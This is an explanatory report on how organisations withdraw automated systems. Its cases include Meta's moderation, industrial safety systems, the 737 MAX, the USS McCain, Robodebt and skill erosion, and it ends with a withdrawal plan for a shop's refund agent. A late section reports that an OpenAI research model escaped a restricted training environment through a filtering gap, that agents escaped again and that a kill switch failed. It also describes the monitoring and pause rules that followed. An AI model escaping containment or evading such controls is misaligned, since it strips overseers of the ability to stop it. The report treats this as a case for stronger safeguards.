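Both accounts can be true. If human reviewers made ten errors in every 100 decisions, a 13 per cent reduction would still leave 8.7 per 100, across an enormous number of posts. Meta's published figures for the first half of 2026 are mildly encouraging. Precision was about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, and views of nudity on Facebook fell, which Meta credits to language models. Software faults can still temporarily undo such gains. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals.

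Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a policy of letting AI take the lead on each kind of content only once it has consistently beaten the existing system in every test. Meta compares the models with its most experienced reviewers, but its account gives no pass mark. The models learned from past human decisions, and as slang and tactics change, Meta will need people to keep making new ones to train and check the models.

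In May 2026 Meta cut 8,000 jobs, some of them in the teams that deal with abuse, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. If the contractors leave too, Meta could not bring back human review as quickly as YouTube did. TikTok also put several hundred British moderation jobs at risk in August 2025 as it shifted work to AI and to other offices.

In October 2026 the Oversight Board began new research on moderation by language models, with confidential early access to Meta's system. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists possible benefits, including better explanations for users and less distress for reviewers. It also lists concerns, including bias, invented facts, trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and how the system would behave in a crisis.

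### A person for every complaint

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024, lets platforms fully automate the original moderation decision. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain, so the rule covers both posts wrongly removed and posts wrongly left up. This protection is narrower than a general right to a human decision because it requires human involvement only after a user complains.

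Having people review only appealed removals keeps their workload manageable. If each review took five minutes, YouTube's 325,000 appeals in the second quarter of 2020 would have required about 27,000 hours, compared with 950,000 hours for all 11.4 million removals. But this rule doesn't help people who never appeal.

It is harder to tell whether the human step works. Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, but a low reversal rate, like a low rejection rate at an approval step, can mean either that the software is accurate or that reviewers approve its decisions without properly checking them. The law also sets no standard for how closely a person must look at each complaint. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence when they appealed. Meta denied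 breaking the law. If the Commission is right, reviewers would have little information beyond what the software already had.

Meta has promised a similar step worldwide for the most serious penalty, with people making the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* argues that most users whose accounts Meta disables get little explanation and generally have no direct access to human review. It doesn't count these users, but the Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on the subject. Meta could keep its promise and the complaint could still be accurate if few appeals reach a final decision. A platform could check this by publishing how many users appealed the disabling of their accounts, how many of those appeals a person read, and how many accounts the human reviewers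 restored.

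## Industrial control: withdrawing automation from plants, ships and aircraft

Unlike a platform's mistaken closure of an account, a refinery explosion can't be reversed, so engineers in industries such as oil, gas and chemicals don't rely on the system that runs a plant to also keep it safe.

### Two systems in one plant

A process plant has a control system that keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. It also has a safety system that acts only when conditions become unsafe. For example, if the pressure in a reactor passes a set value, the safety system closes the inlet valves, and the plant normally stays in that safe state until someone resets it.

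The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers these safety systems in its standard IEC 61511. The first edition (IEC, 2003) required plants either to build the control system to the same demanding requirements as the safety system, or to keep the two separate enough that the control system could not compromise the safety system. Plants normally choose separation.

The main reason to separate the control and safety systems is that a single fault could otherwise create a danger and disable the protection against it. In guidance published with the standard, IEC (2003) gives the example of a shared valve that fails, so the safety system can't use it to shut the plant down. Separation also lets engineers change the control system often without applying the stricter safety requirements each time, and it makes the safety system easier to test. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and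 Separate?* (2017), a set of slides from an industry group, adds that separation helps protect the safety system from hackers.

The benefit depends on the two systems failing independently. Under the 2003 rules, a plant must assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Suppose the safety system fails to act one time in 1,000 when needed, and nothing else would prevent an accident. If the failures are independent, the plant can expect an accident about once in 11,000 years. If just 1 per cent of the control system's dangerous failures also disable the safety system, it can expect one about every 1,000 years.

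These limits apply no matter how long a system has been in service. Unless a plant builds its control system to the standard, it must assume that the system reduces any particular risk by a factor of less than ten. The 2003 edition also normally requires a manual shutdown control, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the safety system's computer. It rules out artificial intelligence in one class of general-purpose controllers that plants adapt for safety work.

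Separation is harder to demonstrate in newer plants. Older plants typically had separate networks and engineering workstations for the control and safety systems, and often separate suppliers. According to The 61508 Association, plants increasingly connect both systems to one network, and engineers may reprogram both from the same workstation. Passwords normally protect the safety system, but an agent with an engineer's login might reach both. An owner who relies on separation has to check that the agent can't act on both systems.

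### Language models and safety decisions

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the American cyber security agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology monitors and controls physical equipment. The document advises that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

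The agencies' objection is about reliability. They don't object to software making safety decisions, since a plant's safety system already does that without human approval. But engineers can specify and test a program that closes a valve above a certain pressure far more completely than they can test a language model. The exclusion could in principle be lifted, but the agencies set no test for lifting it. The standards that might supply one are unfinished. One part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a planned international specification, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

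The agencies accept AI for other work, such as predictive models that look for signs of wear in equipment and language models that analyse data the plant has sent to its business network. They prefer that plants send data out this way because it gives the AI no permanent route back in. They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

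Under the same advice, owners should set thresholds in advance for returning the plant to conventional automation or manual control, and should plan how to bypass or replace the AI. Their contracts with suppliers should let the operator switch off AI features. Staff need to keep their manual skills and practise checking the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. The advice is voluntary, and each owner has to choose the thresholds.

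### Boeing's fuselage robots

In 2015 Boeing started using robots to build fuselage sections for its 777 airliner. They drilled holes and installed about 50,000 fasteners that mechanics had fitted by hand. The robots worked on both sides of each panel, and the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line* (2019) reports that Boeing struggled to synchronize the robots inside the fuselage with those outside. Staff worked more overtime and had to finish some jobs after the aircraft had left the factory.

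Boeing began replacing the robots in the forward and aft sections in the second quarter of 2019 and expected to finish by the end of the year. Mechanics now attach flexible tracks to the fuselage for automated drills to travel along, then insert the fasteners by hand. Boeing had also redesigned parts of the work to use fasteners that were easier to fit than rivets.

This was only a partial return to human labour. People took back the fastening, which depends more on manual skill that is hard to put into words, but the drilling stayed automated. Boeing's *777 Quality Information* says that robots still assemble the middle section of the fuselage. The company claims that the new method needs less manual work than the robots did and gives better quality. The claim about manual work is plausible, because people had to correct the robots' mistakes, but Boeing has published no figures.

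Boeing could make the change without a crisis because it already used the tracks on its 787 and in later stages of 777 assembly. It also still had its mechanics and planned no change in total staffing. Tesla similarly cut back automation in 2018. The Los Angeles Times reported that highly automated car and battery lines had undermined early production of its Model 3.

### The controls of the USS John S. McCain

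Around 2011, the US Navy began fitting destroyers with touch-screen controls for steering and speed, hoping that as few as three sailors could run a bridge that sometimes held a dozen or more. The USS John S. McCain received its system in 2016. ProPublica reporters Miller, Rose and colleagues found that the system raised so many false alarms that the captain, Alfredo Sanchez, stopped trusting it.

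Early on 21 August 2017, as the ship approached the crowded Singapore Strait, Sanchez ordered the crew to switch the controls to a backup mode that gave them more direct control. In the normal mode, steering moves from one station to another only when sailors at both stations press a button. In the backup mode, one station can take over steering without the other's agreement, so that sailors elsewhere can still steer if an attack destroys the bridge. The Navy had not made the risk of such one-sided transfers clear to its crews.

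When Sanchez divided steering and speed between two sailors, steering went to the wrong one. The helmsman, who had steered the ship alone only six times, turned the wheel and got no response. A small box of green text on each screen showed which station had control, but neither sailor noticed it. The two throttles on the screen had also become unlinked, so when a sailor reduced speed, only one propeller slowed and the ship swung to the left. It hit a tanker 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman reported losing steering, and ten sailors died.

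The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found nothing wrong with the steering system itself. Its report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, gives the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. According to findings reprinted in PassageMaker, the board also concluded that the design of the touch screens made the crew's errors more likely, and that pressing an emergency override button, which nobody did, would have restored control of steering and probably prevented the collision.

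When Sanchez tried to withdraw some of the automation, he removed a safeguard he didn't know about. Knight Capital's staff made a similar mistake when they removed new code from the servers that were working. A fallback mode needs its own tests, and its users need to practice with it, because people tend to use it when they are already in difficulty.

The Navy surveyed its crews after the accident, and USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, said that physical throttles were probably the crews' most common request. Their preference doesn't prove that the levers are safer, but the NTSB had independently concluded that levers give immediate feedback by touch. *Navy putting physical throttles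 on destroyers* (Schogol, 2019) explains that the levers would work alongside the touch screens and could be locked together, and that anyone on the bridge could see if they were not aligned.

The levers would have made the unequal speeds obvious, but they would not have prevented the transfer of steering to the wrong station. The Navy also improved training, issued new instructions and planned simpler touch screens.

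The US Navy announced the new throttles in August 2019, two years after the collision, and planned to refit 32 existing destroyers over about seven years. In May 2023 the crew of the USS Fitzgerald were still training for controls that their ship would not have until the following year, according to Sullivan (2023), in *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*. Some crews therefore kept using the old controls for years after the Navy decided to withdraw them.

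### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

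On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A day earlier, a different crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft, cut power to the motor that moves the tail, and landed safely. After the crash, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, ordered airlines to remind pilots of that procedure. Other 737 MAX aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

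In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its life, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA still let the aircraft fly. On 10 March 2019 MCAS forced down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing another 157 people.

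The risk over a few months may still have seemed small, because the estimate covered a fleet that would grow to thousands of aircraft and fly for decades. If the fleet flew 100,000 aircraft-years in total, to take an illustrative figure, fifteen crashes would mean about one every 6,700 aircraft-years. If 350 aircraft flew for six months while they waited for the fix, they would fly 175 aircraft-years, with about a 1 in 40 chance of a crash.

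Even that risk is high for a full airliner, and the FAA had reasons to suspect that the true risk was higher. The fleet had flown for at most a few hundred aircraft-years before the Lion Air crash. One accident can't establish a rate, but a crash that early would be unlikely if the expected rate were one in several thousand aircraft-years. The FAA's analysis also assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a similar fault in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would react within four seconds.

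The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the tail motor, as the FAA had advised. This had worked on the earlier Lion Air flight, but the Ethiopian aircraft was flying so fast that the crew could not move the tail back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't push the nose down further than pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls. Pilots also have to train for the fault in a simulator.

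### What made each withdrawal possible

| | 777 fuselage robots | McCain touch-screen controls | MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What failed** | Coordination between robots inside and outside the panels | The crew could not tell who was steering or that the throttles were unlinked | Software acted repeatedly on one faulty sensor |
| **Who withdrew it** | Boeing | US Navy | Aviation regulators |
| **How long it took** | About four years from introduction | Two years from collision to decision, then years of refits | 4½ months from the first crash to the grounding |
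| **What replaced it** | Automated drills, with mechanics fitting fasteners | Physical throttles alongside the touch screens | The same function with less authority |

None of these changes fully returned the work to people. Boeing came closest, because it could divide the job into drilling and fastening and already had a good way to do each. The Navy could restore direct control by adding levers to the existing system, but had to do so ship by ship. Regulators could ground every 737 MAX within days because airlines could cancel flights or use other aircraft. But they could not simply have MCAS removed and let the aircraft keep flying, because they had certified its handling with MCAS installed. So Boeing had to make MCAS safe, which it could do because engineers understood the fault and could firmly limit a single movement of the tail.

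All three systems were conventional automation that followed fixed designs, whereas an agent chooses its own steps. Engineers could trace the 737 MAX crashes to particular design choices and check that the new software removed them. An organisation whose agent makes a serious error may never find such a clear cause, so it has more reason to restrict the agent's permissions than to rely on a repair. An agent also has more access to restrict, since it may hold logins to a dozen systems, while MCAS could move only one part of the aircraft.

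The case for a separate safety system applies well to the online shop, because it doesn't depend on how the main system works. The refund cap in the shop's payment system is already a simple one, as long as the agent has no login that can change it. Such limits can widen, as when Boeing more than quadrupled MCAS's authority during development. Staff also need to see at a glance whether the agent or a clerk is handling a case, as the McCain's crew needed to see who was steering.

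Deciding what counts as a safe stop is harder. IEC 61511 requires engineers to define a safe state for each hazard, such as closed inlet valves. An aircraft in flight has no such state, since somebody has to keep flying it. An agent's work may be somewhere in between. If a clerk switches off the refund agent halfway through a batch, some customers will have their money, some will have only a promise of it, and the stock records may match neither. The shop should decide beforehand which payments the system will cancel, which it will let through, and who will write to the customers.

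## Why withdrawals happen, stall or fail

The US Navy took two years to decide to bring back physical throttles, while YouTube began returning to human reviewers within months. Technical difficulty explains only part of such differences. Researchers have compared larger sets of cases, many of them from government, to find out what makes organisations give up automated systems.

### What studies of cancelled systems found

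*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identifies 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. It examines 12 of them closely and draws on interviews with 23 people. Agencies were already using 31 of the systems when they gave them up. Another 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, and these may have come before anyone used the system.

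| Reason for cancelling (a system can have several) | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that it worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical reporting in the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A critical government review | 12 |

Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. Agencies therefore often needed outside pressure to end a system they had launched.

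*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had succeeded. In most of those 24, the owner chose to withdraw the algorithm. Withdrawals forced by a court or regulator took much longer, often several years. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them.

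The researchers picked cases with plenty of public documents, so the 24 successes don't mean that 60 per cent of such campaigns succeed. Redden and colleagues also relied on experts' tips and public information. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) indicates how much the source of cases matters. It compares 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents with 17 that practitioners described in an anonymous survey. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 public cases but only 3 of the 17 survey cases. Problems with data, design or performance contributed to 14 of the survey cases.

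The survey had only 28 usable responses, and respondents thought five of its 17 systems should have been abandoned but hadn't been. Many of the survey projects ended before launch, whereas 85 per cent of the public cases ended after it, so the gap reflects timing as well as publicity. Still, a manager who knew only the public cases would expect a scandal to end a bad system, and would miss the projects that people drop quietly because they cost too much or don't work. Most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to continue a project.

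### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits. If the average was higher, the person appeared to owe money.

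This "income averaging" works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. He correctly reports that he has no income. Averaging makes it look as if he earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when he was out of work. If the rules reduce the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (invented figures), he appears to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight and to owe A$5,850. He owes nothing, but to prove it he might have to find old payslips, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year.

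Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that debts calculated this way would not comply with the law. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about averaging in 2017. He told ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

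Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members also rejected averaging many times. But each decision cancelled only one person's debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the department didn't appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate and recommend changes but could not order the government to stop. Ministers and the heads of the two departments involved could have ended the scheme at any time.

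The courts could also end the scheme, once a case reached judgment. In early 2019 Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case for one woman, but the government recalculated her debt as zero, leaving the court little to decide. A second client, Deanna Amato, continued with her case. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone, and days later it conceded in the Federal Court that Amato's debt was unlawful.

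By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The average was roughly A$4,000 per person. In 2020 the government promised to refund more than A$700 million that it had collected and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

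A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In its July 2023 report, it called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's response, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the information commissioner, according to extracts in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

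### Why people with the power to stop a system keep it running

Robodebt's errors cost the people who received the notices money, while the government counted the debts as savings. An agency in that position can see a success in its accounts. Each person affected may lose too little to make a legal challenge worthwhile. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement, according to Johnson and colleagues. Someone with a false debt of A$4,000 could never justify that alone. A shop whose agent wrongly refuses refunds has the same problem on a smaller scale, since each refusal saves it money.

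People also defend decisions they have already made. The psychologist Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) by asking business students to allocate a company's research money. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it more in the next round than students who were told someone else had chosen it.

A manager who spent $50,000 on an agent may keep it even though it saves $2,000 a month but loses $3,000. The $50,000 is gone either way, and a new manager would switch the agent off. The government was further committed to Robodebt because it had already counted the expected savings in its budget. Ending the scheme meant finding that money elsewhere and admitting that it might have to repay what it had collected.

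Public denial makes a commitment harder to drop. When a user reported harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by America's National Eating Disorders Association, a vice-president of the association accused her of lying. The vice-president withdrew the accusation after other users objected, and the association took the chatbot down. Johnson and colleagues found that owners who accepted criticism at once could act on it sooner.

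### Nothing to go back to

Some organisations want to stop using an automated system but can't do so cheaply. The state of Indiana hired a company to automate its welfare system, which then wrongly denied food stamps, health cover and other benefits to thousands of people. Redden and colleagues report that the contract still bound the state even though the system didn't work as promised. The two sides fought a long and expensive court battle. Terms that let the customer suspend the service, and set out who pays in the meantime, are much cheaper to negotiate before signing a contract than afterwards.

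Withdrawing an automated system can disrupt other systems that have come to depend on it, which Johnson and colleagues call a "domino effect". A chatbot on a website is easy to remove, but when courts struck down algorithms that decided who received care, officials had to quickly build a new process and train human assessors. If the shop's stock and accounting systems take their figures from the refund agent, switching it off will interrupt them too.

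Withdrawing automation can also be hard because the people who used to do the work may have left. The eating disorders association had dismissed its helpline staff shortly before the complaints about Tessa, so removing the chatbot couldn't bring the old service back. Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts while the 45 affected staff were still there. Managers are tempted to dismiss staff early because automation's savings usually come from doing so. A firm that keeps its staff for six months gives up half a year of those savings but can still reverse its decision.

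### Skills that fade

Keeping the staff isn't enough if they forget how to do the work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to take over when the machine fails. That person gets less practice than before but needs more skill, because a failure is likely to involve something unusual.

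Bainbridge distinguished several kinds of ability that operators lose when they only monitor a process. Physical skill declines without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge is harder to recall when it is rarely needed, and operators learn good strategies only by trying them and seeing the results. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. She noted that they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

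She also warned that the first people to monitor an automated process do well because they once did the work by hand, and that their successors won't have that experience. The best automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore require the most spending on training. She proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or else giving them practice on a simulator.

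*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a north European accounting firm that used software for seven years to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Accountants spread the cost of these assets over many years under complicated tax rules. When the firm removed the software to simplify its computer systems, experienced accountants found that they had forgotten how to do the work by hand and had to relearn it on the job.

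The researchers interviewed 16 people, some several times. They concluded that relying on the software had made both staff and managers complacent, so people paid less attention to what it did, lost more skill and relied on it further. The accountants described past events from memory and nobody had measured their skills beforehand, so the study is better evidence that the problem occurs than of how fast it develops.

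Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues tried to measure the loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They used records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps on the screen during bowel examinations. Afterwards the centres carried out some examinations with the AI and some without. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

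| Examinations | Patients | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without its help | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with its help | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors.

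This doesn't establish that the AI caused the drop. Centres weren't randomly assigned to use AI or go without it, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. The last row of the table is the hardest to explain by deskilling, because doctors with AI found fewer adenomas than they had without it a few months earlier, whereas AI usually raises detection in randomised trials. Either their patients had fewer adenomas to find, or something made detection worse whether or not the AI was on. Deskilling could still account for part of the drop, and a hospital that relies on such a tool has good reason to keep measuring how well its doctors perform without it.

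### What remains after the system is off

Switching a system off doesn't correct what it has already done. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, the owner never reviewed past decisions. As far as the researchers could tell, employers didn't reread the CVs software had rejected. An exception came in 2020, when British exam boards withdrew the grades an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead.

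In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title phrase for what persists after a system is withdrawn, including false labels in an organisation's records and procedures that staff designed around the old scores. The main example is the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag suspected fraud in childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but government reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Similarly, if a shop's agent has marked honest customers as fraudsters, the clerks who take over will keep refusing them until someone removes the marks.

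A withdrawn system may also return. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would happen, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Chappidi and Singh excluded many apparent withdrawals because the owner had changed a feature, waited, or carried on in another city.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI faced few of these obstacles when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. An internal research model had escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

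The people who could stop the work also bore most of the consequences of stopping it. Customers could keep using the models already on sale, so OpenAI needed no fallback for them, and it still had its researchers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly called for the industry to slow down, and a pause was consistent with that.

It was OpenAI's second pause in two months. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI set after the first. Monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. They must therefore stop the work when they are in doubt, whereas the Robodebt scheme continued until somebody proved it unlawful.

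*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the new security measures proved insufficient, and TechSpot reported that the kill switch had failed. The September pause is good evidence that a company can decide to stop quickly, but it is also a reason not to trust an off-switch that hasn't worked under real conditions.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The August rule allows up to an hour before anyone gives that order. Even without that wait, the system would have been too slow to stop the deletion at PocketOS. Preventing damage that quick requires a permission limit, and OpenAI now runs this training without live internet access.

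### A withdrawal plan

An organisation can write its plan before the agent starts work, when nobody has a decision to defend yet. The online shop's plan for its refund agent might have five parts.

1. Fix the triggers in advance. No number of cancelled debts obliged the Australian government to stop Robodebt. The shop checks 200 refund decisions a month and has agreed to reconsider if more than 2 per cent are wrong, which means five or more. An agent that is wrong 1.2 per cent of the time would reach five by bad luck about once in 11 months, so five should lead to a review. Eight should stop the agent. The same agent would reach eight about once in 27 years, but if its error rate rose to 6 per cent, the sample would reveal it within a month nine times in ten. A daily alert on refund totals would catch faster failures.

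2. Name a person who may stop the agent without asking anyone. Knight Capital's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect. The shop should name someone on every shift, give them a working switch, and promise not to blame them for a false alarm. The person who proposed the agent shouldn't be able to overrule them.

3. Staff the fallback and rehearse it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on keeping services running when AI fails, argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The eating disorders association lacked the people, and the accounting firm had the people but not the skill. A guide for software teams that Bara cites recommends regular "manual days". If the shop's clerks handled all the agent's claims on one working day a month, they would decide about 40 claims in four hours, at a cost of about $120. The shop also needs to know who would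 find the other 81 hours if the agent stayed off for a month.

4. Test the order of shutdown. Untested changes made things worse at Knight and on the USS John S. McCain. The shop should first block payments in the payment system, then cancel the agent's logins, then list unfinished cases for the clerks, and only then disconnect the stock and accounting systems. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) likewise advises organisations to identify the systems that depend on an AI system before they retire it. The last step is to reopen the decisions the agent made since its last clean check and remove any false marks from customers' records. A rehearsal with a few test orders would show whether the steps work in that sequence.

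5. Set the conditions for return. OpenAI resumed work after its first pause with measures that didn't hold. The shop should reproduce the fault, show that the repair prevents it, and have somebody outside the project approve the agent's return. The repaired agent should also have to pass the same month-long trial as before its first approval.
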